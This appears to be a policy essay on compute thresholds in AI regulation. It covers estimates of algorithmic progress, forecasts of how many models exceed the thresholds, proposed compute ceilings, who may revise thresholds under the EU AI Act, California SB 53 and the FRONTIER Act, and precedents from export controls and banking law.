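The weakest model above a fixed compute threshold also becomes more capable over time. Three years from now, a developer who uses exactly 10^26 operations will get a model that would take 2.7 × 10^27 operations with today's methods.

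The highest headline estimate of algorithmic progress is 60-fold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and about 4.6 × 10^20 after three. One chip running at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second could finish the smaller training run in about two weeks.

### Why the estimates differ so much

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that nearly agree. In these, the required compute halves every 8, 6 or 7½ months, so it falls by a factor of 2.8 to 4 each year. The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley.

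MIRI grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that score. The slopes ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, and the steepest was based on six models released within seven months. The median was 16-fold, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60. The author's forecast for the following year was lower, at about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

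A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* blamed the high figure on two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, arguing that their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author reran the numbers without them and got 44-fold, with the median still at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but still distrusted the method because its results were so scattered. When asked for a forecast, the critic predicted that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year. The author also thought this likely.

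Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from measuring different things. The best-known threefold estimate covers only the original training run, in models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's figure includes later training and measures catch-up, which is how fast others can reach a level that somebody has already reached. Those who catch up can learn from the leader's model or train on its outputs. The catch-up rate is the right one for predicting how soon a dangerous ability will be available below a threshold, but not for predicting how much the best models will improve if their compute stays the same.

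The data are also thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and estimated rates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, from data its authors considered too sparse to rely on. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute had kept falling fivefold every month, the reduction over a year would have been 5^12, or about 244 million times.

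Most of the compute figures are estimates. MIRI used both "confident" and "likely" figures from Epoch AI's *AI Models* database, which may be wrong by factors of 3 and 10 respectively. If a line covers one year and the figure at one end is ten times too high, the yearly rate is also wrong by a factor of ten. Developers also make progress look faster than it is when they tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks.

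Some of the measured progress may come from larger runs rather than new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. The paper estimates that progress was about 2.1-fold a year, and that 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from changes that help large runs more than small ones. If so, a developer who keeps runs small to avoid a threshold would gain less from better methods than the averages suggest. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times as large.

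| Reduction per year | Estimate | 10^26 after one year | 10^26 after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 4.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3× | Best-known estimate, original training only | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

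Epoch AI's best guess of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls has an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year. A legislature cannot choose a number that will work at both ends of that range. At the low end, matching the capability of a model trained today with 10^26 operations would still take more than 10^25 after three years, so the European threshold would cover the new model. At the high end, it would take less than a hundredth of the 10^23 operations at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

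### Forecasts of how many models are covered

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the thresholds. They start from the total compute available for AI work and assume it grows about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and running models.

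They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took 90% of the total, and the next tenfold band took 8.6%. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern holds. They also have to assume how much of the year's training compute the single largest model uses, and let it vary between 5% and 50%. The program draws models at random from each size band until it has spent the band's compute, then counts those above each line. They ran it 1,000 times. These are the medians:

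| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by year's end | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26, total by year's end | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 10^27, total by year's end | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

For the end of 2028, the 90% interval is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The last row counts one year's releases and the other rows are running totals, so they are not directly comparable. Based on the medians, about 48 new models would pass 10^25 during 2028, about three times the 15 that would be within a factor of ten of the largest. The ratio is eleven only if the 15 are compared with the running total of 165.

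When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, their intervals contained every actual count. This is a weaker test than one on other years would be, because they had used the same years to set up the model.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its projections on the largest training run instead of total compute and reaches similar numbers. Its median estimates are about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, which match the figures Crowell & Moring quote. For the same dates, a cautious scenario gives 10 and 61 models, and an aggressive one gives 80 and 528.

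The actual counts are less certain than the forecasts imply. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP in a list that runs to mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. The count of 33 is consistent with Kumar and Manning's projection, which is about 34 at that point. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch AI marks as speculative. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute.

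Training compute may have grown more slowly than the forecasts assume. In September 2026 the largest run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run would by then have exceeded 3 × 10^27. Developers may have trained such models without disclosing the compute, or they may have chosen not to train them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the disappointing results of GPT-4.5, a very large model, strengthened doubts about simply enlarging the original training run.

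Chip sales provide another check on Kumar and Manning's figure of 4.1, which is a weighted average of a past trend of 6.3 and a forecast of 3.4. The forecast has the stock of computing power growing 2.25-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is consistent with that part of the forecast. The rest of the forecast growth depends on AI work taking a larger share of the chips every year, and that share cannot exceed 100%.

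Neither forecast counts models as the law defines them. Some of the models will be available only in China, some produce only video, and companies that modify other developers' models may add to the number. Still, if most of the 165 reached the European market, each of the 36 people in the Commission's evaluation unit would have more than four to handle. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that it had not committed to doing so.

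### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A law could keep the number of covered models steady by defining its threshold relative to the largest training run. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator looks up the largest model at the start of each quarter. For the next three months, the duties apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. A law could also use rank, as Epoch AI does in its database, where a model is "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

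A top-ten rule and a one-tenth rule respond differently when one company trains a far larger model than its rivals. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26, so the one-tenth rule covers new models from 5 × 10^25 upwards. A company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27. At the next update the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and rivals planning runs of 10^26 or 4 × 10^26 no longer have any duties. Under a top-ten rule, the new model would displace only one other model from the top ten.

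Both versions depend on knowing what other companies have done. With the ratio rule, if the estimate for the largest run is three times too high, so is everybody's threshold. A developer starting a long run also can't be sure what the threshold will be when it ends. A run planned at 20% of the largest is covered at first, but after six months of fivefold yearly growth it is only 9% of the largest and is no longer covered. Fixing the threshold on the day training starts would solve that, but models released in the same week could then be subject to different rules.

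The more serious drawback is that a relative threshold stops covering dangerous capabilities sooner than a fixed one. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed to match a given model by a factor of three each year. If the threshold is fixed, developers can match today's best model below it after about 25 months. If the threshold rises with a frontier that grows fivefold a year, they can do so after only about ten months, when the threshold and the compute needed are both about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

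Whether it matters that a relative threshold drops older models depends on the danger, as Kumar and Manning recognise. If the law's purpose is to find abilities that no model has shown before, it makes sense to examine only the leading models. But instructions for making a nerve agent remain just as harmful after a better model comes out. For that kind of risk, a relative threshold works only if society has meanwhile built defences against what older models can do.

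### Ceilings that have to fall

Failing to cover a model does less harm when the law requires developers to publish a report than when it is meant to stop anyone from building a catastrophic system. Supporters of a compute ceiling therefore worry mainly about algorithmic progress, which allows stronger models under the same ceiling every year. They argue that the ceiling has to come down.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a fixed ceiling of 10^27 operations for training a model. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, after three years a developer could lawfully build a model that would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations to train today. The proposal counts the teacher's compute towards a distilled model's total, and it also limits the speed of running a model to 10^20 operations per second. A computer at that speed would need about 116 days to perform 10^27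 operations.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would start with much lower thresholds, which a treaty body would revise as it followed trends in AI development. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly below what models near the state of the art used in August 2025, and would monitor runs above 10^22. Between 50 and 100 existing models exceed the ceiling. Because anyone can download many of them, the draft would not ban their use, but it would prohibit training them further beyond 10^23 operations. It would also restrict research into more efficient methods.

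Some proposals go lower still. The 2025 review *International Agreements on AI Safety* includes a proposed ceiling of 10^21 operations, a hundredth of the level at which the EU's lightest duties for general-purpose models begin.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, makes the clearest case for lowering the ceiling over time. Barnett wants governments to be able to stop the training of dangerous models, because stopping their use is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

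Lowering the legal number is not enough, because inspectors can't watch every computer. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the draft treaty would regulate clusters larger than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip. Leaving a smaller cluster unmonitored is tolerable because it is so slow. Even 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would take nearly two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24.

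Better methods remove that protection. Suppose a dangerous model takes just over 10^24 operations to train now, and the number needed falls tenfold a year. After one year, 16 chips could train the model in about ten weeks, and after two years in one week. To keep the training time at two years, the authorities would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to one or two after the first year, and to less than one chip after the second. If the number of operations fell threefold a year instead, the limit would reach one chip during the third year.

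Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably become unworkable if progress continued until one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He therefore thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some limits on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a more hopeful possibility. If most gains appear only in larger training runs, a ceiling on compute would itself slow the progress that undermines it. But AI systems that can do AI research would speed up that progress again, and controls on human researchers would have little effect on those systems.

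### Objections about enforcement and liberty

Many of the chips are already untracked. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth being smuggled into China through Malaysia. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is about 75,000 chips, which is within Barnett's range for training a frontier model. Barnett replies that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and that very few factories make the chips, so governments can still track new ones. He would require chips to report their location before they can run. He accepts that the absolute number of untracked chips matters, even if they are a small share of the total.

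States would also have to let rivals inspect even their military sites and secret research programmes. Barnett points to the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. Satellite images and electricity records could replace some visits. If countries don't trust the monitoring of chips, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, though they would then lose the benefits of running existing models. The START precedent fits data centres better than research, because data centres, like missiles, are easier to count than training methods.

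If a state breaks the rules anyway, the last resort is force. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement abroad. This is the weakest of his replies, because a government can accept limits at home and still refuse to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

The objection that compute limits restrict liberty gets stronger as the limits are lowered. A rule for clusters of 10,000 chips affects a few companies. A rule for clusters of 16 affects universities and small firms, and a rule for single graphics cards would extend state oversight into people's homes. Limits on research would restrict what scientists may study and discuss, and Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers to check that they comply.

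Barnett answers that the restrictions can be narrow. People could keep using existing models, small or specialised training runs could continue, and the research limits would ideally cover only work that makes AI more capable in general. The draft treaty would require logs and other safeguards against disclosing personal data and trade secrets in training data. He also favours renting computing power to small users through the cloud instead of selling them chips, which would keep the hardware where inspectors can visit it.

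The more freely researchers can publish efficient methods, the sooner a ceiling has to cover small computers. Restricting a small group of specialists early could therefore avoid restricting millions of owners of ordinary hardware later, but only someone who already expects catastrophic models will think that worthwhile. Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated and develop monitoring methods now, so that they could still impose the ceiling later. Even these measures would make it harder for a small laboratory that poses no danger to buy its own chips.

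## Who may change a threshold, and in which direction

If a ceiling has to come down, someone must have the power to lower it. Thresholds that only trigger duties also need correcting, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators to update them as technology and markets change. Raising a threshold removes some models or companies from the law's scope, and lowering it adds more.

| Law or bill | Who can change the threshold | Direction | How |
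|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | A delegated act, normally followed by three months for objections |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology | Up or down | A new act |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Each state's legislature | Up or down | A new act |
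| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, a bill) | An under secretary of commerce | Up only | A regulation, at least 180 days before it takes effect |

### What the AI laws allow

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full new legislative process. The article names two developments to consider, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models.

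The law firm Pinsent Masons also sees a case for moving the threshold in either direction. Raising it would fit the EU's drive to reduce regulatory burdens, while lowering it would recognise that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown others how to use less compute.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates the limits on the Commission's power to change the threshold. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, opposes the extension. Either body can revoke the power at any time. After the Commission adopts a new threshold, each body has three months to object, and either can extend this period to six. The new threshold takes effect if neither objects.

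California gives no official a comparable power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It can recommend raising or lowering the thresholds, but its recommendations have no effect unless the legislature acts. Even if the legislature responded promptly to the first report, the change would normally not take effect until January 2028.

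The US *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that never passed, would have created a similar arrangement. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have recommended any changes to a definition based on 10^26 operations. The recommendations would have had to depend on what models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, so the Secretary could have proposed a lower threshold if smaller models became dangerous.

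New York and Illinois wrote California's compute and revenue figures into their own statutes. If California raised its compute threshold to 10^27, its act would no longer cover a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, but the other two acts would still cover it until those legislatures made the same change.

### The FRONTIER Act's upward-only clause

Of these texts, only the federal bill is designed to let a regulator raise thresholds but not lower them. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could increase the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the thresholds, and the clause includes no power to lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must determine whether an increase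 is warranted and publish the reasons, but the clause doesn't require the same review for a decrease.

The Under Secretary may raise a threshold but not lower it. In using this power, the official must set each threshold at the level that best includes the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes the others, taking into account algorithmic and hardware efficiency, development costs, inflation and the effect on the companies concerned. On these criteria alone, a breakthrough in training methods could justify reducing 10^26 to 5 × 10^25. Because the power covers only increases, the most the official can do in response is leave the threshold unchanged.

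An Under Secretary might be able to undo an earlier increase. The bill requires the Under Secretary to follow the ordinary federal procedure for regulations, under which "rule making" includes repealing a rule. If one Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 in 2028 and a successor repealed that regulation in 2030, the statutory threshold of 10^26 would presumably apply again. A company could argue that the repeal is a decrease, which the clause does not authorise, and a court would have to decide. Even if the repeal were allowed, only Congress could lower the threshold below 10^26.

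The restriction matters more because the bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. States would then struggle to cover models exempted by an increase in the federal threshold.

The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a frontier model by the compute threshold, so raising the threshold also narrows this emergency power. If the threshold were 10^27 operations, a dangerous model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations would be exempt from the reporting duties and outside this emergency power.

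The clause is defensible because it lets a company that trains below 10^26 operations plan for years knowing that no official will bring it under the act. It also prevents officials from extending federal regulation to small developers that Congress meant to leave alone. The drawback is that any reduction in the threshold has to pass both houses of Congress.

### What has happened to the AI numbers

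California's drafters changed the numbers in SB 53 before it became law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood that September, lists amendments made to address opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, so a company with $300 million in revenue moved from the heavier duties to the lighter ones. They also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

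An earlier version of the act let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The amendments replaced that power with the yearly recommendations. This made later changes slower in both directions, including increases that industry might want.

All of these changes narrowed or weakened the bill, but they are limited evidence of a ratchet. Sponsors often ask for more than they expect to get, and bargaining over a bill differs from revising a law that companies already follow. Pressure for tighter rules has since returned, most recently with Newsom's November proposals. The threshold alone is a poor guide to whether a law is getting stricter, because a legislature can add to the duties without changing the threshold, or raise the threshold and impose stricter duties on those still covered.

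In the EU, governments and experts have asked for the threshold to be changed, but it has stayed the same. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising it and adding a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief national governments on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

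In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a press report. The note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority. In April, with no commitment yet made, Bertuzzi described a conflict between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable.

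The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 amended dozens of provisions of the AI Act but not Article 51, and the threshold in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July is still 10^25 floating-point operations. If the Commission adopted a new figure in December 2026, it would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest. So far the European threshold has stayed the same, which widens its coverage as developers train models with more compute, whereas repeated increases would narrow it.

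Agreement on whether to raise or lower the threshold is hard partly because the answer depends on the threshold's purpose, which the Commission has to choose first. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, recommends using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with regular reviews by officials and expert groups. Epoch AI had already counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, so that purpose favors a higher threshold. Someone who wants the law to cover every model able to help with a serious attack could argue for a lower one, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

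### Computers for export

The United States has far more experience of revising a limit on exported computers. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to send computers above a certain speed to many countries. Officials calculated the speed from the processors' specifications and expressed it in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Rules announced in October 1995 sorted countries into four tiers. The third included China, India, Pakistan and Russia, and exporters could send faster machines there to civilian buyers than to military ones. The licence limits for that tier rose as follows:

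| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Congress tightened the system once, through the defence authorisation act for 1998, after American computers turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and they needed a licence if one of the reviewing agencies objected within ten days. Civilian sales between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, which the 1995 rules had exempted, came back under review.

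Congress also slowed later increases. The President could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a report justifying the change and waiting 180 days. If processor speeds doubled every 18 months, ordinary new computers would be about 26% faster by the end of the wait. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop exceeded the old 2,000 level, and Apple advertised it as a computer the government classed as a weapon. In 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days, during which speeds would rise about 8% at the same rate of progress.

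From 1995 to early 2002, the limit for military buyers rose 95-fold and the one for civilian buyers 27-fold. Over nearly the same period, the top speed on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers rose 42-fold, from 170 billion operations per second to about 7.2 trillion. Relative to the fastest computers, the rules became looser for military buyers and tighter for civilian ones. But a computer that could help design a warhead in 1995 could still do so in 2002, so in terms of absolute danger the increases weakened the controls somewhat.

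The government's main reason was that it could not control machines that were available everywhere. In *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the study behind the 1995 limits for offering no empirical support for its claim that such computers had become uncontrollable. In 2002 the GAO again asked for a more thorough analysis, this time of the increase to 190,000.

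By then the GAO also doubted whether MTOPS was a sound measure. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) pointed out that a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that was faster than any machine the rules stopped. Lowering the MTOPS limit would not have solved this, since a limit low enough to prevent clusters would have covered office computers.

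In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts high-precision floating-point operations and weights them by 0.9 on vector processors (chips built to do the same calculation on many numbers at once) and 0.3 on others. The new limit was 0.75, the score of a machine with non-vector processors and a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second (0.3 × 2.5). Although the new measure was better, the department still had to raise the limit repeatedly, and it has since reached 70.

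The US has moved faster to tighten limits when officials saw an immediate threat. It introduced limits on AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Technical limits can therefore fall as well as rise. They rose when ordinary products reached them and exporters complained, and they fell after a scandal or when officials considered rivalry with another state more important than lost sales. An AI threshold is likely to face regular pressure to rise as more companies cross it.

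### Bank size

Banking law provides an example of a larger increase that had less of a technical cause. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve could set a higher threshold for some of those rules on the advice of a council of regulators, but the clause gave it no power to set a lower one. This power to move a threshold only upward is a precedent for the FRONTIER Act.

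In 2018 Congress itself raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Adjusting for inflation since 2010 would have raised it to about $58 billion. Congress made the rest of the increase because it judged that banks between the two figures were not dangerous enough to need the full rules.

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023. Its chief executive had urged Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. In an April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve concluded that its own lighter approach since 2018 had made supervision less effective. The full rules might still not have saved the bank. The Fed's stress tests at the time focused on recessions with very low interest rates, but the bank lost money because rates rose.

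The 2018 act still let the Fed apply stricter rules to a bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets if it judged them necessary, so the Fed could have acted on Silicon Valley Bank without new legislation. A power to bring an institution back under stricter rules protects the public only if officials notice the danger and are willing to act.

### When good results raise the next target

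Economists use "ratchet effect" for a different problem, in which a company holds back because performing well would bring it a harder target next time. The standard account is Martin Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), which starts from how Soviet planners set factory quotas.

In Weitzman's model, a manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit produced above the year's target. The planner then sets the next target in this way:

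next target = current target + normal growth + λ × (actual output − current target)

Here λ is the share of any surplus that the planner adds to the next target. An extra unit brings the manager *b* this year. It also raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on, and each increase costs the manager some bonus. At an interest rate *r*, these losses add up to *b*λ/(*r* + λ) in today's money. What is left of the bonus is:

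*b* × *r*/(*r* + λ)

If the interest rate is 10% and λ is one half, only a sixth of the incentive remains, so a manager offered $6 for an extra unit will work as if offered $1.

A fixed compute threshold does not have this effect, because a developer that trains an excellent model with 2 × 10^26 operations faces the same 10^26 threshold next year. Weitzman's problem arises in AI law only if the regulator bases later obligations on earlier results, the developer's own results affect those obligations, and the developer can conceal or reduce its results.

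Safety standards could meet those conditions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' risk frameworks and review those requirements every year. The frameworks must draw on industry best practice. Suppose one developer learns to block 99% of dangerous requests while its rivals block 90%. If the Under Secretary makes 99% the new minimum, that developer loses its margin for error and risks penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so it would be safer reporting 92%.

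How much a developer holds back depends on whose results set the standard. If the official used the average of five equally weighted developers, each developer's influence on its own target would be one-fifth as large. In the example above, the developer would then keep five-sixths of the reward for improving instead of one-sixth. A standard based on the best performer puts the whole effect on the leader, but the leader may still want to publish because its rivals would then have to pay to catch up.

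Compute thresholds could have the same problem if an official could lower them in response to better methods. A developer might tell the regulator, in confidence, that it can now match last year's best model with a tenth of the compute. The regulator would then have a good reason to lower the threshold, which would bring the developer's next small models under the law. If the official could only raise thresholds, developers would not have this reason for secrecy. The benefit may be modest, since companies already hide their methods from competitors. Erben, Negele and colleagues note that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation.

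A limit on automated AI research could encourage waste rather than secrecy. If California let companies give at most 20% of their compute to AI agents doing research, and lowered the cap for those that used only 12%, companies would have a reason to use the full 20% every quarter. The state could avoid this by basing the cap on evidence of danger, not on past use.

### Four ways to keep a threshold movable

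A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The legislature then has to review the threshold, but companies can't know what will apply after that date, and opponents can end the whole law by blocking renewal. The risk of capture, meaning that a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it oversees, is greatest when doing nothing favours that industry.

Drafters can reverse that default by making only increases expire. If an official raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, the increase could last two years, after which the threshold would return to 10^26 unless the official renewed the increase and published reasons. Companies that wanted the higher threshold would then have to make their case again. The higher threshold could continue to apply to training runs that started under it, so that a model did not acquire new duties partway through training.

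Indexing changes a threshold by formula. It works well for revenue thresholds because official inflation figures are public and hard for one company to influence. There is no neutral formula for compute thresholds. Indexing to the largest training runs would raise the threshold, while indexing to algorithmic progress would lower it, and published estimates of that progress vary too widely to determine how fast. A formula removes officials' discretion over later changes, but choosing the formula still requires discretion, and companies would lobby over that choice.

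Scheduled reviews make it easier to see when a change is overdue. Article 51 requires a change "when necessary" but sets no date for deciding whether one is needed. California's yearly reports should show when the legislature is ignoring its advisers. Reviewing a compute threshold every two years may be too slow, because if efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls ninefold between reviews. Frequent reviews reduce legal certainty only slightly, as long as most of them end with no change and the official publishes the evidence. If a review considers only whether to raise the threshold, as in the FRONTIER Act, most of its evidence will come from companies that want it raised.

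A power to raise or lower a threshold lets an official follow the evidence, but it leaves companies less sure whether the rules will apply to them. It also draws lobbying from both sides, which are unevenly matched because a developer just above the threshold knows exactly what an increase would save it, while most of the people a decrease would protect don't know that the question is open. Large developers that already comply may support a lower threshold because it would impose the same costs on smaller rivals.

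A long notice period reduces the uncertainty. Under the FRONTIER Act, a change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to obligations that arise from then on. The same rule could govern decreases. Suppose an official publishes a cut from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 in April, and it applies only to training runs that begin after it takes effect in October. A developer that started a run of 6 × 10^25 in March could finish it under the old threshold.

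That protection would also cover a dangerous model already in training. A regulator that can designate individual models, as in the EU, can deal with such a case without changing the threshold for everyone else, so the general threshold can change slowly.

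## Do regulated firms stay just below the line?

A general threshold that changes slowly gives developers years to plan around it. Whether they do depends on what they save by staying below it and how much performance they give up. If many stay below, unusually many models should fall just under the threshold and very few just over it. Economists call this pattern bunching and have measured it under several older rules.

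### A small model

Let x be the compute used in a training run, in units of 10^26 FLOP, so that the American threshold is x = 1. Suppose the developer's profit, in millions of dollars, is

v × log10(x) − 100x

and that it drops by a further amount F, the cost of complying with the law, once x exceeds 1. All the figures are invented. The first term is the value of a better model: every tenfold increase in compute adds v million dollars. The second is the cost of the compute, at $100 million per 10^26 operations. The formula leaves out income that doesn't depend on compute, so only differences between results matter, not whether a result is negative.

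Without the law, the developer adds compute until the next operation costs as much as it earns, which happens at x = v/230. A developer with v = 300 would choose an x of about 1.3, where the formula gives −96, compared with −100 at the line (x = 1). Dropping to the line costs this developer about $4 million, so it will do so if F is higher than that. A developer with v = 1,000 would choose an x of about 4.3. Dropping to the line would reduce its result from 203 to −100, so it would do so only if F exceeded about $300 million.

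| Compliance cost F | Largest planned run that the developer would cut to 10^26 |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.15 × 10^26 |
| $4 million | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| $10 million | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| $100 million | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| $300 million | 4.3 × 10^26 |

Duties that cost little to meet therefore lead only developers that would have ended up near the threshold to cut back their training compute. Those developers lose little by cutting back, because the last operations in a well-planned run add barely more value than they cost. If distillation or longer inference recovered half of the lost value, an F half as large would be enough to make them cut back.

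In California, developers have the strongest incentive to stay below the threshold before they first cross it. A company that has trained one model using more than 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, so keeping its next model below the threshold spares it little more than that model's transparency report. In the EU, the heavier duties apply to each model separately, so developers have this incentive with every new model.

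### What compliance costs

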